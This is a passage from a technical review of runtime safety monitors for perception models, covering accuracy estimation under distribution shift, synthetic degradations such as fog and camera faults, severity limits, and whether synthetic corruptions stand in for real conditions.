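Deng and Zheng also edited the photographs with transformations not used in training, such as cutting out patches, slanting the picture and changing the colour temperature. The neural network's estimates remained reasonable and were closer than the straight line's on all nine datasets in the comparison. This is some evidence that the method does not merely recognise the six effects used in training, although the new effects were also artificial.

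The method assumes that the training transformations can approximate whatever happens in the real world. If a new dataset contains entirely different classes of object, the predictor still produces an estimate, but it is wrong. The paper suggests first rejecting such datasets with an out-of-distribution detector. The neural network also needs many large artificial datasets, whereas the straight line has only two numbers to fit and works with as few as 50.

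### Accuracy estimates on real shifts

*Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory et al., 2021) found that common distances between datasets, including the Fréchet distance, do not give reliable estimates of model performance when predictors are fitted to synthetic image corruptions and then tested on natural shifts. The difference of confidences, the amount by which a model's average confidence falls between familiar data and new data, was a better signal.

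Guillory and colleagues show that synthetic tests can mislead. On synthetic corruptions, all their methods for estimating a model's accuracy beat a baseline that uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, and the Fréchet distance did about as well as the difference of confidences. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong, only the difference of confidences beat the baseline. Even that method made the estimates worse for certain kinds of synthetic shift.

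Distance still helps when combined with confidence. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) added a distance check to a leading confidence-based estimator. The combination was significantly better than the original estimator on 12 of 13 classification tasks, whose subjects ranged from cancer cells to animals.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) applies Deng and Zheng's basic design to object detection. It scores a detector's predictions on many corrupted copies of several datasets and fits a linear regression from the scores to the detector's performance. It then tests the regression on an uncorrupted dataset not used in the fitting. This is stricter than testing on more corrupted copies, because the regression has to generalize from artificial shifts to a real difference between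 datasets.

The broadest comparison so far, *ODP-Bench* (Yu et al., 2025), covered 29 datasets, 10 algorithms and 1,444 trained models, and concluded that existing methods do not handle diverse and complex natural shifts well. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the methods taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, so a shift that biases the model's predictions also biases the evidence. It proposes adding evidence from a large general-purpose model that handles unfamiliar data better.

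Another problem, which Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, is that the same change in the data can have different causes. Their example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will not renew. One month, recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a step that joins two database tables may have failed and written zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The activity columns change in the same way in both cases, but the effect on the model's accuracy is different.

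Leest and colleagues tried two standard estimators. Importance weighting gives more weight to past subscribers who resemble the current ones, which assumes that the subscribers have changed. Optimal transport pairs current records with past ones and carries over the known outcomes, which makes sense if only how their data is recorded has changed. The figures are average errors in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that missed cases and false alarms both reduce.

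| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed database join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator works when its assumption is right. With both changes at once, both estimators do worse than simply assuming that nothing has happened.

Leest and colleagues also propose degrading data deliberately, but they choose the faults later than Redyuk, whose domain expert lists possible errors before deployment. They use the data pipeline's records, such as how many joins failed today, to find out which fault has occurred, and reproduce that fault on old data with known outcomes. They then reweight the old data to match the current population. On twelve tabular datasets with missing values, the average error in the F1 estimate was 2.6 points with this method,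 compared with 4.8 when assuming no change.

The faults in these experiments were simulated, and the main results assume that the records identify every fault correctly. In a twelve-week demonstration on real subscriber data, the method also failed to detect that the model got much worse in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The reproduced faults did not capture the reasons for this decline. True outcomes arrive only after 37 days in this setting, so an operator would have found out more than a month later.

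### Single frames and short windows of video

A car cannot wait for thousands of inputs before it reacts. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, at Queensland University of Technology, used much smaller units to monitor object detectors, which draw boxes around the cars and people in an image. A detector can miss one pedestrian, find another and put a box around a shadow in one frame, so a right-or-wrong label doesn't fit. They instead used mean average precision (mAP), a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or places boxes badly.

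*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) labels individual frames. It runs the detector on annotated images, calculates the mAP of each frame, and labels the worst k% as failures, with k depending on the application. Because failure is relative, an excellent detector and a poor one fail on the same share of these frames, and the label alone does not show whether a failed frame was dangerous.

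These labels came from real street scenes in two public driving datasets, KITTI and BDD, with no artificial degradation. Rahman and colleagues trained the detector on 60% of the images, collected the monitor's labels on another 20%, and tested on the rest. The footage already contained night scenes, rain and clutter, and the detectors were weak enough to fail often.

The monitor receives the detector's internal features and estimates the probability that the frame is a failure. Rahman and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random bad frame as riskier than a random good one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored between 0.795 and 0.902 on the dataset that it and the detector had trained on, depending on which dataset that was and the size of the detector. When they moved both to the other dataset, it scored between 0.587 and 0.856.

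The monitor caught a larger share of the bad frames on the unfamiliar dataset, largely because it warned more often. It flagged between 79% and 82% of them there, compared with between 52% and 66% on the familiar dataset. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it becomes more useful on the unfamiliar dataset, the opposite of what their previous measure suggests. In the case with the AUROC of 0.587, the monitor flagged 81.4% of the bad frames. With so low an AUROC, it must also have flagged at least 28% of the good ones, and probably far more.

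Rahman and colleagues thought that crowded scenes might be harder, so as a baseline they also ranked frames by the number of objects that the detector found. On KITTI with the larger detector, this ranking scored 0.110, far worse than chance. Reversing it, so that the emptiest frames are flagged first, gives 0.890, which is better than the 0.846 that the trained monitor achieved with their chosen internal features. This may be because one mistake affects a frame with two cars more than a frame with twenty. On BDD the reversed count reaches only about 0.64, well below the monitor's 0.80.

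A frame's mAP can also jump because a tiny change in viewpoint may make a detector lose an object and find it again. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) therefore labels windows of ten successive frames. It calculates one mAP for the whole window and assigns it to one of five classes, each 0.2 wide. A window with an mAP below 0.4 counts as critical. Because this threshold is fixed, unlike one that marks the worst k% of frames, a better detector would have fewer critical windows.

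The labels in this experiment came from a mixture of real and degraded data. Rahman and colleagues trained each detector on one dataset and collected the monitor's labels on annotated video from another, so the shift was real. During training they also used an image library to add random fog, snow and rain. Their results do not show how much the artificial weather contributed, but critical windows were probably common without it, because the detectors' overall mAP on unfamiliar datasets was only 0.43 to 0.49.

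The tests used a third dataset. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of acceptable windows, the monitor caught 88% to 95% of the critical ones. The better of two simpler monitors caught at most 71%. Choosing the exact class was harder, and the monitor got it wrong for 18% to 35% of windows. It took about 3 milliseconds to run, compared with 28 for the detector.

### Matching the label to the response

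The right label depends on what the system will do with a warning. If a car can ignore one reading and keep the previous speed limit, input labels are the natural choice because they mark whether that particular reading is wrong. Slowing down, however, is a response to conditions that will probably still be there at the next sign. A condition label keeps the monitor from treating one correct reading in thick fog as a reason to speed up again. Vardal and colleagues' labels therefore suit their responses, reduced speed and stopping, better than they would suit rejecting single outputs.

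Batch labels fit slower decisions, such as whether to retrain a model, send a sample for human labelling or repair a data source. In week 6 of Leest and colleagues' demonstration, a failed database join affected a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. A change in the payment method codes mattered more. A monitor that checked one subscriber at a time could not have shown which problem to fix first.

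Batches also have to be large enough to give a steady label. If a component is right 70% of the time, a batch of ten usually contains between five and nine correct answers. In a batch of 1,000, accuracy stays within three points of 70% about 95% of the time. Rahman and colleagues chose their window length of ten frames by experiment, and it is a compromise between a steady label and a quick warning.

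The monitors also differ in the information they receive:

| Monitor | What one label describes | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Vardal and colleagues | A combination of haze and blur | The raw image |
| Rahman and colleagues, single frames | One frame | Internal features from the detector's last layer |
| Rahman and colleagues, windows | Ten successive frames | Internal features from many layers |
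| Deng and Zheng | An entire test set | Statistics of the classifier's internal features |
| Schelter and colleagues | A batch of table rows | Percentiles of the model's outputs |

A monitor that receives the raw input can run alongside any component, even one whose internal workings are secret, and can raise a warning before the component finishes. However, it has to learn what a degraded image looks like. A monitor that uses the component's internal features doesn't have to learn this, but it is tied to one version of the component. Retraining the component changes the features it produces for the same image, so engineers have to retrain the monitor even if the component's failures have barely changed.

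Rahman and colleagues compared the detector's internal features with features from separate networks trained to recognise objects or places. Internal features did better overall, but the margin varied. When they moved a small detector from KITTI to BDD, internal features scored 0.856 and the place-recognition network scored 0.837. With a larger detector, the scores were 0.825 and 0.637. The advantage of a separate network is that a fault in the detector cannot distort it. Internal features are usually unavailable for a model behind a cloud service, so the monitor can use only the customer's inputs and the model's answers.

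## Choosing degradations that reflect the operating environment

Vardal and colleagues did not need anyone to label their degraded images, because each copy inherited the label of its original. This works only if the degradation leaves the correct answer unchanged. With Ω(x) for the ground truth of an input x and T for the transformation, the condition is

Ω(T(x)) = Ω(x)

A transformation that changes an input's correct label produces false failure labels. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a classifier that answers 9 is right but is marked wrong if its answer is compared with the original label.

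Mild blur is a safe case because a slightly blurred photograph of a 50 sign still shows a 50 sign, as anyone can confirm by looking.

A completely whited-out sign is harder to label, because neither a person nor a network can recover the digits from the image. The original label is still correct if it describes the sign beside the road, but not if it describes what a viewer can read in the image. The speed limit is still 50, and a car that reads the sign as 80 will drive too fast. A safety monitor has to warn about such errors, so it should learn from labels that describe the road. Developers training the classifier should leave these images out, since the classifier could only learn to guess from them.

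The sign classifier classifies a blank picture as a 50 sign, so it gets whited-out 50 signs right by luck. A monitor trained on right-or-wrong labels would therefore receive identical blank pictures, some labelled as failures and some as successes. Engineers can avoid this by labelling every image with no information left as a failure, whatever the classifier's output.

*A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction when generating tests. The system should respond much as before to a slight change in an image, but after a severe one, such as a broken sensor or light, it should handle the fault correctly. The sign classifier cannot handle such faults alone, because it always picks one of its seven limits.

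Whether an edited patient record can keep its label depends on what the edit represents. Suppose engineers change a systolic blood pressure from 128 to 182. If the edit imitates a nurse's typing error, the patient hasn't changed and the original diagnosis is still correct. If it imitates a sicker population, the patient's pressure really is 182, and a doctor might diagnose hypertension. The edited data is identical in both cases, so engineers have to decide what each edit represents. The label still holds after an edit that represents a fault in measuring or recording, but a doctor may have to relabel the record if the edit represents a change in the patient.

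Recording faults also differ from column to column. A blood-pressure cuff may be off by a few units, while a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms is off by a factor of 2.2. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) therefore models the possible errors as a probability distribution, defined separately for each application and, if necessary, for each data point. It draws many samples from this distribution and counts how often the prediction changes. This method needs no ground truth because it compares predictions only with each other, but the sampling restricts it to data with few columns. Engineers who want failure labels could draw errors from the same kind of distribution and compare the predictions with the known diagnosis.

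### Finding the influencing factors

A systematic search is more likely to find problems that nobody thought of than a list of whatever comes to mind, such as fog and heavy rain. One established technique is the hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, which dates from the chemical industry of the early 1970s. A team takes each part of a system, lists its parameters and combines them with fixed guide words. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, where the team combines the parameter "flow" with the guide words "too much" and asks what would happen if the valve let too much through.

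*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied this technique to computer vision. It followed light from its source through the air to an object, then into the camera and the software. It defined seven locations along the way, with 52 parameters in total, and combined each parameter with 17 guide words. For example, "less" applied to the transparency of the air suggests fog or smoke, and "part of" applied to an object suggests a sign half hidden by a branch. Nine experts spent a year on the analysis, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. The 884 combinations produced 947 entries, because some combinations had several meanings and others had none.

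Some evidence suggests that the checklist's entries describe real difficulties. Zendel (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, adapted the checklist to stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, and ran nine programs on several public datasets. The programs tended to have more difficulty with images that contained hazards from the list.

A list this long needs filtering. Zendel and colleagues advise users to write down the task and the conditions in which the system must work, then check each entry against them. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, started from a version with 1,470 entries. They removed those about algorithms, several cameras working together and changes over time, because editing a single image cannot imitate them, which left 954. Of the 50 image transformations in two software collections, 45 matched an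 entry. Of these, 31 could be applied at any strength, and the experiment used eight.

Eight transformations are a small sample of 954 hazards. Hu and colleagues chose from existing functions, so their experiment excluded any hazard that nobody had written a function for. Engineers building a monitor would do better to start with the hazards and write the missing functions, or at least list the hazards they left out.

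Failures of the camera itself need a separate search. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) goes through a vehicle camera part by part, covering the lens, the body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the processor that produces the final picture, and lists 26 failures. They include obvious ones, such as dirt, ice and a cracked lens, and some that would be easy to overlook, such as a processor that stops removing noise, or the laser of a distance sensor damaging the camera's image sensor.

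They turned 15 of these into image operations with 130 settings in all, including 25 levels of blur and 36 patterns of dirt. For dirt, scratches, ice and raindrops, they laid a picture of the defect over the clean image. This produces the uneven damage that the road-sign experiment lacked.

Ceccarelli and Secci left out nine failures and merged two others with similar-looking failures. Three of the nine produce no image, which ordinary software can detect without a trained monitor. Three more, including heat and salt water, can spoil an image in so many ways that no single operation represents them. They also wanted to rate the risk of each failure but found no data to base the ratings on, so their catalogue lists what can happen to a camera but not how often.

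A description of the operational design domain should help developers choose degradations, but in practice it may be too vague. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems. One described a requirement to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Heyn and colleagues also report that the design domain can depend on which data are available. Degradations chosen from such a description would leave the same gaps in the monitor's training as in the original data.

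Incident records can reveal factors that a planning exercise missed. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Fog and dust make an image hazy, but glare puts a bright patch over part of it, which uniform haze and blur do not imitate. Such records mostly contain failures that led to a crash or a complaint, so they miss errors such as a sign misread on an empty road.

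### Simple image operations

The best-known set of ready-made transformations comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, is a standard test for image classifiers.

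| Group | Corruptions | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light particles, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a rapid approach |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on a lens or window, fog, changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, file compression |

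These functions are free, fast and easy to repeat, but Hendrycks and Dietterich chose them for diversity, with no particular machine in mind. The JPEG corruption, for example, is irrelevant to a car that never compresses its camera images. The fog corruption also only approximates real fog, because it blends a random cloud texture into the photograph without accounting for how far away anything is.

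Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training classifiers on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how classifiers handle unfamiliar ones. A related problem can arise when building a monitor. If engineers produce failures with the same blur function the component was trained on, the component may handle the artificial blur better than a real smeared lens. The failure labels would then make the component look safer than it is.

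One kind of noise can be a risky substitute for another when training a monitor, even if the two look alike. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 corruptions on 7,718 participants. Four kinds of noise reduced people's accuracy in much the same way, and so did five kinds of blur. Networks also responded similarly to Gaussian and uniform noise when the damage was moderate, but under heavy noise they did better with uniform noise. A monitor trained on failures from uniform noise might therefore warn too late about Gaussian noise, even though an engineer comparing the two images might see no difference.

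### Fog and other physical models

A physical model calculates what the camera would record. For fog in daylight, the usual one is

I = R·t + L(1 − t), with t = exp(−b·d)

R is the colour of an object in clear air, L is the colour of the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and I is the colour that the camera records. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d and on b, which measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is 2.996/b.

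With b = 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 metres. An object 20 metres away keeps exp(−0.6), or 55%, of its signal, and one 60 metres away keeps exp(−1.8), or 17%.

The haze formula from the road-sign experiment is this same equation with the severity e in place of 1 − t. However, it uses one severity for the whole picture, as if everything in it were equally far away. That is nearly true for a cropped road sign, which is flat and fills most of the picture, but it can be badly wrong for a street scene. A haze of 0.45 is right for a car 20 metres away, but it leaves a pedestrian at 60 metres with 55% of the signal instead of 17%. The detector might find this pedestrian in the artificial image but miss the same person in real fog, and the monitor would then have learned that such conditions are safe.

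The equation can also give the severities a physical meaning. If the sign is 30 metres away, the four haze levels above zero in the road-sign experiment correspond to these visibilities:

| Haze severity | Visibility |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 515 m |
| 0.40 | 176 m |
| 0.64 | 88 m |
| 0.80 | 56 m |

Engineers could compare these figures with weather records for the roads where the car will drive, which they could not do with a range chosen by eye. But the figures change with the distance to the sign. For a sign 60 metres away, a haze of 0.80 corresponds to a visibility of 112 metres.

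To add fog to a whole scene, the model needs the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) added fog to Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs taken with a stereo camera. The camera's distance estimates had errors and large holes. To fill them, they divided each photograph into small patches of similar colour, treated each patch as a flat surface, and borrowed surfaces from similar patches nearby where data were missing. They then calculated the transmission for every pixel and smoothed it, keeping the edges of objects sharp.

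Most Cityscapes photographs show clear skies, and fog added to a street full of sharp shadows doesn't look like fog, so Sakaridis and colleagues kept only pictures with an overcast sky. They also required that the program had taken the fog's colour from a pixel that showed sky. Of 3,475 carefully annotated photographs, 550 passed. The researchers made five foggy versions of each, with visibilities from about 600 metres down to 50.

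Distance errors remained a problem in the original foggy images, where the colours of surfaces sometimes left false patterns in the fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reduced this problem by using the annotations to find object boundaries. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoided it by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where the distance to every point is known. The fog looks much more realistic, but the component's errors could come from the artificial streets instead of the fog.

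The annotations carry over from the clear photographs, so, as with the whited-out sign, they can mark objects that are no longer visible. At a visibility of 50 metres, a car 200 metres away keeps less than a thousandth of one per cent of its signal, so every detector will miss it. Whether that should count as a failure depends on the vehicle's speed. A slow vehicle can stop long before it reaches the car, so engineers might score only the objects within its stopping distance. The missed car matters much more at motorway speed.

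### Learned generators

Formulas cannot easily imitate headlights reflected on a wet road or the spray behind a lorry. Vardal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using generative adversarial networks (GANs) instead, which can learn these effects from photographs. In a GAN for rain, one network edits clear photographs to look rainy while another learns to distinguish the results from real photographs of rain. Each improves by competing with the other. The method doesn't need photographs of the same street in both clear and rainy weather.

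Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from pictures step by step. To edit a photograph, a program can add some noise to it and let the model remove the noise, guided by a description such as "heavy rain at dusk". Adding more noise makes the model redraw more of the scene, which can make the rain look more convincing but is also more likely to change details of the original.

Those changes can make the inherited labels false. A generator might turn the 3 on a 30 sign into an 8, or remove a distant pedestrian. The haze formula can hide a digit but never replaces it with another. Engineers cannot use the component to check whether a label is still correct, because they are trying to measure the component's mistakes. They need people or a second, more reliable model to check a sample. Protecting the labelled part of the picture from changes would keep the label correct, but it would also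 keep the rain off the part the component has to recognise.

Severity is also harder to control, because "heavy fog" may mean something different in each picture, whereas engineers can raise a number in a formula in equal steps. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that synthetic data can look realistic to a person and still differ statistically from real data, so its users have to show that it is valid.

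The simple formula seems better for adding fog to a small cropped sign, because it is physically sound and cannot alter the digits. Learned generators are more useful for whole street scenes, provided somebody checks the labels.

### Setting the limits of severity

Vardal and colleagues recommend taking the limits from the operating environment. For a system that will work in constant fog, the fog in the data should range from the lightest that occurs there to the heaviest that engineers expect. This is sensible for effects with a physical unit, such as visibility in metres, but harder to apply to dirt on a lens, which few people have measured.

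Another approach is to ask what people can still recognise. Hu and colleagues argue that if a change in an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the component's either. To find the limit, they showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in them. For every transformation they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image.

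The study measured severity using visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the original image's visual information is left after a transformation. Subtracting this value from 1 gives the visual change, which ranges from 0 for an undamaged image to 1 when nothing is left. The limit is the visual change at which people's accuracy becomes significantly worse than on the originals. The study did not use the transformation's setting to measure severity because the same setting can have opposite effects. For example, brightening may make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a pale one.

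| Transformation | Limit for ImageNet photographs | Limit for small CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People coped with less damage to the small photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, like the road signs. Hu and colleagues therefore say the limits apply only to the kind of images used to measure them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) similarly found that tests on 32-by-32 images do not predict how robust a neural network classifier is on larger ones. If the road-sign system got a better camera, engineers would have to set its severities again.

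None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met their requirements with 95% confidence, but some fell short by very little. For example, the accuracy of one common network fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise within the human limit.

The human limit, the point at which a person can no longer read a sign, helps decide what a component should withstand. A monitor's training data should also include images beyond that limit, up to the worst conditions the car may meet, because the classifier is unreliable there and the monitor has to detect this.

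Engineers also cannot assume that the component fails wherever people do, so they have to run it to find out. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, three of the 21 networks were more accurate than people once noise had destroyed over 85% of the visual information. The human limit also comes from people glimpsing one still picture, whereas a driver can watch a sign for several seconds while approaching it.

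The spacing of severities between the limits also matters. Shen and colleagues divided the scale of visual change into 40 equal parts and found that ImageNet-C's five severities reach between 33% and 59% of them, depending on the corruption. The Gaussian noise images covered almost none of the lower half of the scale. A monitor trained on those images would get very few examples of mild noise, although a component may first begin to fail at that level.

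Shen and colleagues instead drew the settings at random from the whole range. This random sampling covered between 59% and 100% of the scale with a fifth as many images, but it left gaps for some kinds of noise because the damage grows very quickly as the setting rises. Engineers should therefore check how much the images have changed, as well as whether the settings are evenly spaced.

### When there are too many combinations

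Real influencing factors occur together, and a program that simulates them has to apply them in the right order. Fog affects light before it reaches the lens, the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise and the processor compresses the result. Uniform haze and blur can be applied in either order, since each only takes weighted averages of colours, but the order matters for noise. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts random noise to about a third, so a program that blurs an image after adding noise removes much of the noise it added.

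The number of combinations soon becomes a problem, as *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) points out for systematic testing in general. The road-sign experiment used two factors at five levels each, which gave 25 datasets. Six such factors would give 5⁶, or 15,625, and applying every combination to 4,110 photographs would produce about 64 million images.

This is still possible for tiny images of road signs, which would fill about 200 gigabytes uncompressed. The same number of two-megapixel camera frames would take up nearly 400 terabytes. There are also too many combinations, 15,625, for anyone to check that each is realistic. Engineers can start by removing those that may hardly ever occur, such as thick fog with strong sun glare.

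Pairwise coverage requires far fewer datasets. Software testers use it to ensure that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of each other factor. Six factors with five levels each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 375. Each dataset covers 15 of these combinations, so full coverage requires at least 25 datasets.

Twenty-five images are enough for six factors, no more than the road-sign experiment used for two. Each factor has levels numbered from 0, meaning no effect, to 4. Each image uses a different pair of values p and q, both from 0 to 4. Its six factor levels are p, q, p + q, p + 2q, p + 3q and p + 4q, with 5 subtracted until each result is below 5. For instance, p = 1 and q = 2 give the levels 1, 2, 3, 0, 2 and 4.

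These 25 datasets contain only 500 of the 2,500 possible three-factor combinations. For example, slight haze, slight blur and dim light might be harmless in pairs but make a sign unreadable together, and the plan may never test all three at those levels. Covering every three-factor combination takes at least 125 datasets, which is still less than 1% of the full set.

Another drawback is that every one of the 25 datasets except the clean one has five of the six factors switched on. The classifier might fail on nearly all of them, which would leave the monitor with few examples of mild fog or a slightly dirty lens. This matters more for a monitor than for ordinary software testing, where triggering a fault once may be enough, because a monitor has to learn where safe conditions end. Adding datasets with one factor at a time, at each of the four levels above zero, brings the total to 49, or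 201,390 images, which seems a sensible minimum for six factors.

Engineers who label each image by whether the component got it right can simply give every copy its own random mixture of factors and severities, with common conditions appearing more often than rare ones. This doesn't work with condition labels, because engineers need many images degraded in the same way to measure the component's accuracy under one combination.

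## How closely synthetic degradation matches real conditions

A car drives through real fog, but its safety monitor may have trained only on fog from a formula. Someone who calls the artificial fog a good substitute may be making any of three claims, which are easy to run together:

- The ranking claim is that models come out in the same order. If classifier A beats classifier B in artificial fog, it also beats B in real fog.
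- The accuracy claim is that a given model loses as much accuracy in artificial fog as in real fog.
- The monitor claim is that a monitor trained on artificial fog gives real foggy images the right risk level.

Researchers who compare models mostly test the ranking claim because they want to know which model to choose. People who build a monitor have usually chosen the component already. They can trust their failure labels only if the accuracy claim holds, and the monitor's warnings only if the monitor claim holds.

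The ranking claim can be true while the accuracy claim is false. Suppose a team tests three sign classifiers and gets these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy in artificial fog | Accuracy in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 66% |
| B | 78% | 59% |
| C | 72% | 53% |

The order is the same in both columns, and their correlation is 1 because correlation ignores a constant difference. But under the 70% threshold Vardal and colleagues set for normal operation, all three classifiers would count as "normal operation" in artificial fog, while the car should slow down with any of them in real fog.

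Equal classifier accuracy in synthetic and real fog would not show that the monitor works in real fog, because the monitor has to detect the danger from the picture. Suppose a classifier reads 55% of signs correctly in both, but the monitor measures fog by how grey the darkest pixel is, which works on synthetic fog because the haze formula turns black pixels grey. A real camera may automatically raise the contrast of a foggy picture, making the darkest pixels black again. The monitor would then report normal operation while the classifier misread nearly half the signs.

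For the monitor to work, images that look alike to it must carry the same risk, whether weather or software degraded them. This can hold even where the accuracy claim fails. Suppose real fog with a visibility of 90 metres does as much damage as artificial fog set to 60 metres. If the real fog also looks like the artificial fog to the monitor, the monitor will still get the risk level right.

### Whether models keep their ranking

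*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested the ranking claim on semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or sky. All the models had trained on the Cityscapes street photographs. The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to other Cityscapes images, using only severity 3 of 5 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The real test used ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

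Each model's score was its mean intersection over union. This metric divides the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotators assign to a class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over all classes. The models' scores on synthetic and real data were then compared using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

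| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall result was similar with two other scores, and slightly stronger when Agnihotri and colleagues used each model's score on its worst corruption instead of its average score. They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, and that researchers therefore don't need to photograph bad conditions. The caption of their main figure limits this conclusion to "relative analysis", meaning comparisons between models.

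That limit makes it a ranking claim. The correlations would be the same if every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, so they don't support the accuracy claim. The study also didn't involve a monitor.

Even the ranking claim has little support for fog and darkness. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between models that a straight line accounts for, is 75% for snow but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. The fog result is plausibly weak because the ImageNet-C fog function ignores how far away things are, and the night result because the brightness function makes photographs lighter instead of darker.

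The frost function lays a picture of ice over the photograph, yet it predicted the models' ranking in real fog much better than the fog function did. Artificial snow gave the best match of all, although Agnihotri and colleagues point out that it looks different from real snow to a person. Such differences hardly matter for choosing the best model, but they matter a great deal for a monitor, which has only the image's appearance to go on. A monitor trained to detect ice crystals may fail to detect fog.

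*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH (2025)*, a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats the conclusion that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real shifts. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, but tests the detectors only on synthetic corruptions.

Part of the 0.759 correlation may arise because newer models tend to be better at everything. The models on Agnihotri and colleagues' list range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and general improvement over that period would by itself make scores on two difficult test sets rise together.

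Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already found a way to correct for this in a study of 204 image classifiers. They fitted a curve, β, which predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on a shifted test set from its accuracy on the standard one. They call the amount by which a model beats this prediction its effective robustness:

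ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard set typically get 68% on the shifted set, a model that gets 80% on the standard set and 71% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

One of the shifted sets was ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had helped make by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's original test photographs. For ordinary models, accuracy on the standard set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among models with extra training data or special robustness training, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. They also found no single synthetic change for which robustness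 consistently predicted robustness to the natural changes.

But Taori and colleagues' natural test sets contained newly collected photographs, unusual viewpoints and video frames, and nobody had chosen them for bad weather. The 0.24 shows that a model's ability to cope with artificial blur and noise is a poor predictor of how well it copes with unrelated changes. It is much weaker evidence against using artificial fog as a substitute for real fog.

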